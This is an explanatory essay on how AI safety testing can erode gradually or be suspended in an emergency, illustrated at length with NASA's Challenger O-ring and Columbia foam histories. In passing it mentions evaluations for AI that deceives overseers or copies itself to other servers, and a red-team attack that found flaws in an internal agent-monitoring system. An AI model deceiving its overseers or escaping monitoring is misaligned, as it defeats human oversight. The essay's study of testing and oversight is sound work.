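# Gradual erosion versus emergency suspension of AI safety testing

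## What AI safety testing is and two ways it can fail

AI safety testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, usually before its developer releases it. Each test is called a safety evaluation. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives the people who oversee it. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it.

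Safety testing can weaken in two ways. A company can test each model slightly less than the one before, until little of the original testing remains, or someone in authority can suspend the tests all at once because of a crisis. The two problems have different remedies, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the testing works.

### What companies test for

Most of the rules for testing are in safety frameworks, which are documents companies publish to list the dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The three most common dangers in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.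 Some frameworks add others, such as a model that copies itself onto other servers and earns the money to keep running there.

A company usually starts by working out how a model could contribute to a disaster, then picks the level of ability at which it could do so. In OpenAI's framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Testers then try to find out whether the model has reached the level the company picked. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public biology benchmark.

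Testers' effort matters as much as the questions they ask. A model may have an ability that testers find only after experimenting at length with prompts and tools, and seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Less testing can therefore make a model look safer. If a company halves its testers' time, they will probably find fewer dangers, even if the model and the threshold stay the same.

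Nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting a release. Such a rule, called a release gate, forbids the company to release a model, or to use it internally, until the model has passed stated tests. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at the High level until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as sufficient. At the higher Critical level, it promised safeguards during development as well, whether or not it planned a release.

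When the company releases the model, it usually publishes a system card, a report describing the tests and their results. For most outsiders, the system card is the main evidence of how much testing took place.

### Who does the testing, and who makes the rules

The company's own staff do much of the testing. Outside evaluators do some of it, mostly with little view into the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which evaluators send prompts to a version of the model through an external interface and have no access to the systems in which the company develops and uses it. The companies also word their promises of outside testing loosely. Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to it "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible".

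Closer access began only in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI for six days to investigate an incident. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more such visits, but there may not be enough people to make them. Brundage and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the non-profits and government institutes that specialize in this work employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

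The largest government tester is Britain's AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million. The American center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). British access to American models has also depended on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed the decision in the autumn.

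The United States has a federal review of new models, but companies can decline it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. Under Section 3(c), the order authorizes no mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may stay out, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The review concerns cyber capabilities, and its benchmarks are secret. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)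 criticizes this arrangement for leaving no outsider able to catch errors. As of September, the White House had not published the review's framework either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public would therefore have no way of knowing if the testing shrank.

Most release gates are therefore rules that companies set for themselves, though state law adds some force to them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The European Union's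 code of practice goes further on one point by requiring companies that sign it to bring in qualified outside evaluators.

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

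### Erosion, suspension and open revision

Gradual erosion is a series of small reductions in testing, none of which anyone treats as suspending the testing rules. For example, an imaginary company gives outside evaluators six weeks with each new model. It cuts this to five for the next model because the last release went well and the evaluators know the routine. The model after that gets four weeks, and the company drops a test that no model has ever failed. Two years later the evaluators have ten days, although no one ever decided that ten days could replace six weeks.

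Suppose the same company, still at six weeks, learns that attackers are using a rival's model to shut down hospitals. Its chief executive announces that the company will release its own model to defenders tomorrow, without the outside tests, until the attacks stop. This is an emergency suspension, a single acknowledged decision to set aside a test requirement because of a crisis. The paperwork would probably be a waiver, a formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement.

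The company could instead publish a new version of its framework that cuts the six weeks to three. This is an open revision, a published and dated change to a safety rule that the company makes without claiming an emergency. All twelve frameworks that METR compared allow for updates, so a revision is within the rules. It may be wise or foolish, and it can tighten the tests as well as loosen them.

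Five observable marks distinguish the three.

| Mark | Gradual erosion | Emergency suspension | Open revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | Small, close to what happened last time | Large, often a whole requirement at once | Any size, in either direction |
| Does anyone declare the rule suspended? | No | Yes, and they name the crisis | No; the company replaces the rule in public |
| Who decides | Many people over time, often those who run the tests and the schedule | One senior person or body | Whoever has authority over the framework |
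| What the participants believe | That they are following the rule | That they are making an exception to a rule that still stands | That they are changing the rule |
| End date | None, since nobody thinks anything has begun | A date, or the end of the crisis | None; the new rule stands until the next revision |

Some of these marks are easier to check than others. An outsider can look for an announcement or an end date, and estimate the size of a step if the company publishes how long it tested. Beliefs are much harder to check, because the evidence is in internal messages and minutes that companies rarely release.

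Real cases will not always fit into one column. A waiver counts as a declared exception, but a company that signs one for every release has a new routine, even if it records each waiver as an exception. If a manager deliberately cuts the tests in steps too small to notice, the case meets four of the marks of erosion but not the one about belief.

A series of open revisions raises a similar problem. A company could publish five versions of its framework, each a little looser, and end up in the same place as the company with the ten-day tests. Unlike that company, it would leave a public record, so a critic could compare the five versions and object. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, propose a way to read such a record. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's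 release, if its standards are slipping. Barkett and colleagues call this only a partial test, and it would not settle the cause of a revision that comes just after both a safety finding and a rival's launch. Still, without a separate category for open revision, anyone looking for erosion or suspension could count every published change as evidence for it.

### What "normalization of deviance" means

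The best-known account of how standards slip comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In what she called the normalization of deviance, a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm.

Normalization of deviance can happen while staff follow the rules, though people often take the phrase to mean that staff knowingly break them and have stopped caring. Vaughan started out close to that view. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the official report on the accident seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers". *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how Vaughan then used the archives to check the most controversial of the supposed violations against NASA's own procedures, and found that the managers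 had complied with them. Vaughan concluded that the accident was a case of "mistake, not misconduct". Barkett and colleagues similarly write that normalization at AI companies works through "rule-following rather than rule-breaking".

An investigator looking for erosion at an AI company will learn more by asking what the standard was three years ago, and who decided on each change since, than by asking the staff whether they broke a rule. All of them may honestly say no even if the standard has eroded.

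### Why the difference matters

A company worried about panicked decisions to suspend safety testing can require two signatures, written reasons, and an expiry date for any waiver. These requirements do not prevent gradual erosion. Testing could shrink from six weeks to ten days without anyone requesting a waiver, because the people involved would believe they were still following the rule.

Different measures help against erosion. The company can write down the minimum as a number, publish the testing time for every release, and compare each release with the original standard instead of the previous release. Any of these would have exposed the gradual reduction to ten days. They would do little against a chief executive who says openly that the minimum does not apply this month, because they work by exposing departures from the standard, and the chief executive has already disclosed this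 one.

A written number is also useful because a company whose framework requires six weeks of testing can't test for five without breaking its rule, signing a waiver or publishing a revision. A waiver or revision leaves a record that others can challenge. Vague wording lets a company avoid that choice. It also limits what laws like California's can do, since they mainly hold companies to their own frameworks. If a framework promises outside testing "as appropriate", a company that cuts it to ten days has probably broken nothing that an auditor could cite.

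## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage before Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had been finding damage to such rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Over the next four years, NASA and its contractor accepted increasing amounts of damage through formal reviews and signed waivers.

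### The joint and its two O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster was a stack of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. The cases met at field joints, where the rim of one case fitted into a slot in the other and two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to close the gap. Each ring was a little over a quarter of an inch thick, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. A similar joint with two O-rings attached the nozzle.

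At ignition, the pressure inside the booster was supposed to push the putty outward, compress the air behind it and force the first ring, the primary, into the gap. If the primary failed, the pressure would force the secondary ring into place the same way. Thiokol had borrowed much of this design from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint. Tightly fitted insulation kept most of the pressure off the Titan's ring, but the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them and took the full pressure.

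In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. The metal had bent, an effect called joint rotation, which could pull it away from the secondary ring just when the ring was needed. Thiokol did not expect serious trouble from this, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did, and he wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Ray then drafted two memos for a superior to sign, and the second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the memos, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. NASA kept the design and fitted larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten the joint.

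### The first damage and the first waiver

NASA rated every shuttle part by what would happen if it failed. A Criticality 1 part could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew by failing alone. A part rated 1R had a backup, which would also have to fail. NASA gave the O-ring joint a 1R in November 1980, but acknowledged in the rating entry that nobody could verify the backup seal once pressure passed about 40 percent of the expected maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle program, told the Commission that he would have rated the joint a 1 based on that wording.

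A year later, after the second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint from a recovered booster. Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters review before the third flight. Thiokol suspected that gas had shot through small holes in the putty and burned one spot on the ring, and it began testing other ways of laying the putty.

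In 1982 further tests convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup. On December 17 they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1 and recorded that a leak would mean loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. The new rating was stricter on paper, but it also put the joint in breach of a shuttle rule that such systems be "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer one failure and still complete the mission successfully. NASA could redesign the joint or waive the rule. Waivers were usual, since the Commission noted that under NASA's procedures every Criticality 1 part ["must receive a waiver for use"].

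L. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Aldrich and another manager, Richard Kohrs, told the Commission's interviewers that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

NASA had officially recorded that it could not rely on the second ring, but the people who approved the waiver did not think they were sending up crews without a backup. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager, testified that he had assumed both rings would work unless small manufacturing errors added up. Weeks thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

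### How damage on one flight became the case for the next

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated as the damage continued: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of the risk, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The tenth flight, STS 41-B, is an example.

The signal of danger came in February 1984, when the boosters returned with erosion on two primary rings, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint. Thiokol officially acknowledged the damage by filing a problem report, and Marshall began tracking it. In the review, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. It had also cut 0.095 inches out of a ring in the laboratory, and the ring still sealed. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, objected that Thiokol had not addressed how erosion affected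 sealing and noted that Ray disputed its figures for joint rotation. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, thought the joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's and asked for a panel to consider whether the joint needed putty.

Headquarters approved the next flight on March 30. The Commission quotes the approval as "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". After the launch on April 6, a nozzle O-ring was eroded and an O-ring in a field joint showed signs of heat.

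Before the review, any erosion meant that the joint was not working as designed. Afterwards, the engineers expected erosion of up to 0.090 inches, and a damaged ring could count as evidence that they understood the problem. The worst erosion they predicted was 0.005 inches less than the worst they had tested.

NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, asked for a formal review of the joints in April 1984. Thiokol sent a plan in May but didn't give its final answer until August 1985, after eight more shuttle flights.

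Part of the damage came from a safety check. After assembling a joint, technicians blew air between the two O-rings to see whether they sealed. At low pressure the putty alone could hold the air and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 pounds per square inch to 200. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and hot gas went through them to the rings. Inspectors had found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights. Once field joints were tested at 200 pounds, they found damage on more than half the flights. For nozzle joints, the share rose from 12 percent to 56 percent, and then to 88 percent. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew that the check could add to the erosion. They kept the higher pressure because it showed that the primary ring could seal, which is defensible if a little erosion is harmless.

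### The cold flight and the launch constraint

On January 24, 1985, the shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effect of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, recalled that the grease between the rings was black like coal. Cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly, so it may lose contact with the metal as the joint opens. Thiokol tested this by pressing rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

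Thiokol's warning about cold did not reach NASA headquarters. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels: the contractors, the project managers at Marshall, the program manager in Houston, and finally headquarters. In February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made gas leakage past the O-ring more likely and that the next flight might suffer the same damage. It called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, took an 18-page briefing to the next review. By the time the subject reached headquarters on February 21, the briefing had been cut to one page. That page did not mention temperature, the Commission found, and it justified the flight partly by "redundancy", the backup that NASA had stopped recognizing in 1982.

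O-ring erosion on a flight in April 1985 exceeded the calculated limit. When Thiokol took the boosters apart in June, it found that the primary O-ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed. The ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the limit, and gas had also eroded the secondary ring. In July, Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, Marshall's formal bar on flying with an unresolved problem. Under Marshall's definition, the constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it would not occur on the next flight.

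Mulloy understood the constraint differently. He testified to the Commission that it required managers to "address" the latest damage at the readiness review and check that the damage was within their experience. He waived the constraint for all six flights that followed.

| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature | Damage found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | July 29, 1985 | 81°F | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
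| 51-I | August 27, 1985 | 76°F | Nozzle ring eroded in two places |
| 51-J | October 3, 1985 | 79°F | None |
| 61-A | October 30, 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle ring eroded; gas past the primary ring in two field joints |
| 61-B | November 26, 1985 | 76°F | Two nozzle rings eroded, one with gas past it |
| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | 58°F | Nozzle and field joint rings eroded; gas past another nozzle ring |

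These waivers were part of a gradual erosion, although a waiver is also the natural paperwork for an emergency suspension. No crisis prompted them, they led to no deadline for a repair, and issuing them became part of preparing a launch. One manager, Mulloy, imposed the constraint, decided what it meant and waived it. The Commission found that officials at the top two levels knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. It also noted that NASA's problem-reporting rules required launch constraints to go up to the program manager's level, but this one stayed at Marshall. Each safe return also added to the experience that Mulloy used to judge the next flight.

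In December 1985 Marshall asked for long-open problems to be closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol supplied 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although Thiokol was still looking for a repair. When Rogers later asked why anyone would close it at that point, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. *Challenger* therefore flew with no record of the constraint or of a waiver.

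Another, narrower flaw was that Mulloy had placed the constraint on the nozzle joint, but a field joint failure destroyed *Challenger*. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other. Mulloy replied that Marshall blamed the nozzle damage on a leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch, which had let the putty hide a bad O-ring. The field joints were already being checked at 200 pounds per square inch.

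Some engineers had stopped accepting such answers. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering that a similar failure in a field joint could kill people. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" NASA headquarters had received a full history of the erosion at a briefing in August. The presenters called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but still concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next launch.

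### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted overnight temperatures as low as 18°F. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together, and that evening they joined a telephone conference with managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

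Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

Contractors normally had to convince NASA that a flight was safe. Boisjoly testified to the Commission that on that night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund said it took him several days to notice that "the roles kind of switched". The engineers were right, but they could not have met this demand. They had no figures for a launch that cold. They also could not have proved that every seal would fail, because five of the joints held the next morning, as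 the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly.

The decision to launch *Challenger* can look like a sudden override, because managers reversed the engineers' clear recommendation within half an hour. Columbia Magazine reports that the air was 36°F at liftoff, but the joint was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on the previous coldest flight. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of shuttle flights, heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

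However, nobody at the conference thought they were waiving a rule. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint, and Mulloy testified that the launch needed no waiver. He said his much-quoted remark about waiting until April was a protest against inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, argued that the motor had been qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F.

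The case for launching also came from earlier reviews. The argument was that the primary ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, as later tests had shown, and that the secondary would be in position if it did not. The engineers' own limit of 53°F had the same origin, since it was the temperature of the coldest flight that had returned safely. They had accepted the damage on that flight, so they struggled to explain why a colder launch would be too dangerous. When Boisjoly described the soot from the January 1985 flight, someone replied that a launch at 75°F had also produced soot.

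The teleconference is therefore better understood as the last step in a series, though it was a much larger step than the others and a few people took it in a single evening. A written minimum temperature for the O-rings might have changed the outcome. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to report that the weather at sea, where ships would recover the boosters, was outside a written launch criterion. That criterion was only advisory, but it required a discussion. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, which had no such criterion.

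### What the earlier flights showed about cold

The managers had data that night that could have supported the engineers. They looked at the flights with damaged field joints and asked whether the damage went with low temperature. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The undamaged flights were missing from the comparison, and they had nearly all been warm. With every flight included, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above, by the Commission's count. (The boosters from one of the twenty sank, so nobody could inspect them.)

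In 1989, three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reanalysed the 23 flights with known results. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve for the probability of damage at each temperature, and then estimated how likely that damage was to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13 percent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses their paper to warn students against judging a trend from only part of the data.

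The 13 percent estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve far below the temperature of the coldest flight on record. The evidence that cold mattered is much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure at 31°F. But if the risk was near 13 percent, *Challenger* had about seven chances in eight of surviving the joint problem. If it had survived, NASA could have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time someone objected to the cold.

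A 2 percent risk on a mild day would also have been far more than NASA's managers believed they were taking. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

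### Vaughan's three causes

In her book, Vaughan set out to explain how competent people came to believe the joint was safe. Her later chapter *System Effects*, which compares *Challenger* with the loss of *Columbia* to foam debris in 2003, restates the explanation as three causes that worked together.

The first cause was the culture of the group that worked on the boosters. Its members saw the signs of danger one at a time, and none was clear. Some were mixed, because flights with little or no damage followed flights with damage. The two launches after August 1984, for example, had none. Others were weak, because their circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol attributed the damage on the cold flight of January 1985 to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. When damage appeared on nearly every flight, it became routine and no longer seemed to be a warning. Shuttles also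 came back with faults in many other parts, so the O-rings did not stand out.

Vaughan calls the second cause the culture of production. NASA began with a purely technical culture, and political and budget decisions then added pressure to save money and stay on schedule. These pressures were already present in 1973, when NASA chose Thiokol. The evaluators ranked Thiokol fourth of the four bidders on design and development, but its price was the lowest, and the selection officials gave no other factor comparable weight. NASA still halted flights for dangers that everyone recognized, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not stop for a long study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had completed every procedure were also more confident, because they believed they had done all they could for safety.

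The third factor was structural secrecy. Senior reviewers depended on the booster group for data and conclusions, and each level passed up a shorter version than it had received. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for their budget and could not run independent tests. When Aldrich went back through the records, he found that the booster project had not classified erosion as an anomaly and so had never sent up the anomaly reports that would have alerted the program office.

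Vaughan goes too far in claiming that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and their history. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Headquarters heard about the erosion in 1984 and again in August 1985, but Moore and Aldrich had not heard about Thiokol's worries over cold or about the launch constraint. Structural secrecy can explain how information was lost as it passed up the hierarchy during 1985. It is less convincing as an explanation of the night before the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, later told the Commission that he had personally decided not to refer the matter upward that night.

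### Other explanations

The Commission put more weight on the managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and NASA for speeding up the launch schedule without the resources to meet it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's verdict was that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan objects that this account blames NASA's leaders for the schedule and leaves out the White House and Congress, whose budget decisions led to that schedule.

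The two accounts agree on much of the history. The Commission, too, found that NASA had accepted growing risk because it "got away with it last time". They differ over the remedy. NASA reassigned or retired the managers responsible, which would not stop their successors from accepting damage in the same way.

Most of the record suggests that the managers thought the risk was low. This counts against the harsher explanation that Vaughan started from and gave up, in which "amorally calculating" managers knew the danger and gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule. Hardy's refusal to launch over Thiokol's objection is also hard to reconcile with a determination to launch at any cost. Some of the evidence does seem to fit the harsher explanation, particularly the managers' silence toward senior officials on the night before the launch. Pressure probably did affect how hard the managers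 questioned good news, but it could do so without any of them deciding to gamble.

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered a different account in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). They argued that success makes an organization confident, so it trims safety margins that look wasteful until one of the cuts causes a failure. This explains why the danger grew with each success, but it fits the O-rings only in part, because fine-tuning usually means that someone chooses to trim a margin. Nobody at NASA chose to have eroded rings, and the engineers worked out a margin that would contain the damage only after it appeared.

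Feynman wrote in his appendix that readiness reviews developed "a gradually decreasing strictness" because reviewers took a flight's safe return as proof that the risk was small. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" for the rings because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than its expected load without cracking, so a crack under normal traffic means that there was no safety factor. The formula for predicting erosion was also unreliable, since some of the measurements it was based on were twice the value it gave.

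Feynman found that NASA had gradually loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines too, which came from another contractor. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA first applied the rule to separate components instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. Defenders called this limit conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA stopped counting a blade as failed unless it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

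## How the same process returned before Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken through the heat shield on the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how NASA had come to regard foam strikes as routine, although its own design rules forbade them. Much of the O-ring history had repeated itself within 17 years, but this time NASA accepted the damage mainly by reclassifying it.

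### The rule against shedding foam

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at -423°F and liquid oxygen at -297°F. Ice would have formed on a bare tank and broken off at launch, so the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, covered it with foam. Most of the foam was an inch or two thick. Workers shaped thicker pieces by hand around certain fittings. Two of these pieces, called bipod ramps, covered the fittings where struts joined the tank to the orbiter, which carried the crew.

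Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. NASA required the shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a nickel dropped from six inches. That made sense only if almost nothing ever hit the shield, so one design rule banned debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle, or "adversely impact turnaround operations" (the work between flights). Another banned all debris from the tank's critical zone, except material lost through normal heating.

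The Board found that no mission had ever met the debris requirements. NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles after the first flight in 1981. Cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across. The left bipod ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 missions with good enough images. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board asked it to review the images again.

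### How a hazard became a maintenance job

When NASA declared a fault an In-Flight Anomaly, someone had to fix it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA declared one in June 1983, after the first known loss of foam from a bipod ramp, and closed it once technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The closing documents did not mention correcting the cause of the foam loss.

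The grounds for closing foam anomalies grew weaker over the next decade. After foam broke off in 1990, engineers blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in the foam, though experiments for the Board later pointed to other causes. In March 1992 NASA launched a mission with the previous foam anomaly still open for the first time. That June, foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices closed the case separately, one calling the damage an "accepted flight risk" and the other writing that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". In 1993 managers closed two more anomalies partly because the foam loss was "in-family", or within their experience.

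NASA defined an accepted risk as one that was fully known and unlikely to recur, and an in-family problem as one it had already analyzed and understood. Foam met neither definition, because it came off on most flights and NASA never established why. Managers also called foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it only gave technicians more tiles to replace. But the original rule had banned debris that affected turnaround, so foam violated the rule even under this milder description.

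NASA also had a near miss in December 1988, when debris hit *Atlantis* during launch. Mission Control told the crew to inspect the heat shield with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, said the orbiter looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". Inspectors later counted 707 dents and found a tile missing. Gibson thought the heat might have burned through if there had not been a thick aluminum plate under that tile. The debris had come from the nose of a booster, so NASA changed the material there and closed the anomaly. Its investigators had also recommended looking for ways to remove sources of debris or limit the damage, but the orbiter remained almost as vulnerable to foam as before.

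### The strike on STS-112

On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after *Atlantis* launched on mission STS-112, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch corner of the left bipod ramp broke off. It hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank and left a dent about three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The NASA group that reviewed launch images recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly.

Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, chaired the meeting that considered the recommendation. The managers decided not to declare an anomaly, although NASA had declared one for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. Instead, they gave the tank project an "action", an instruction to find the cause and propose a fix. The project did not have to finish an action before the next launch. The deadline was December 5, and NASA planned to launch the next mission, STS-113, on November 10. Managers later moved the deadline to after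 the planned return of STS-107, *Columbia*'s mission, so two shuttles would fly before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

The subject still came up at the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued that foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed, and that experienced workers had built it. The design had in fact changed several times. NASA's safety office added an estimate that the ramp had a 99 percent chance of not shedding foam. To get this figure, it left out three known losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never lost any foam. The Board later put the chance of a loss at about 10 percent, ten times what NASA's estimate implied.

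NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the argument, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new wording acknowledged a danger, but NASA did not change the tank or update its hazard analysis.

STS-113 launched at night, and no camera recorded whether it lost foam. At the readiness review for STS-107, *Columbia*'s last flight, program rules required managers to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. The review documents contain no discussion of the October strike.

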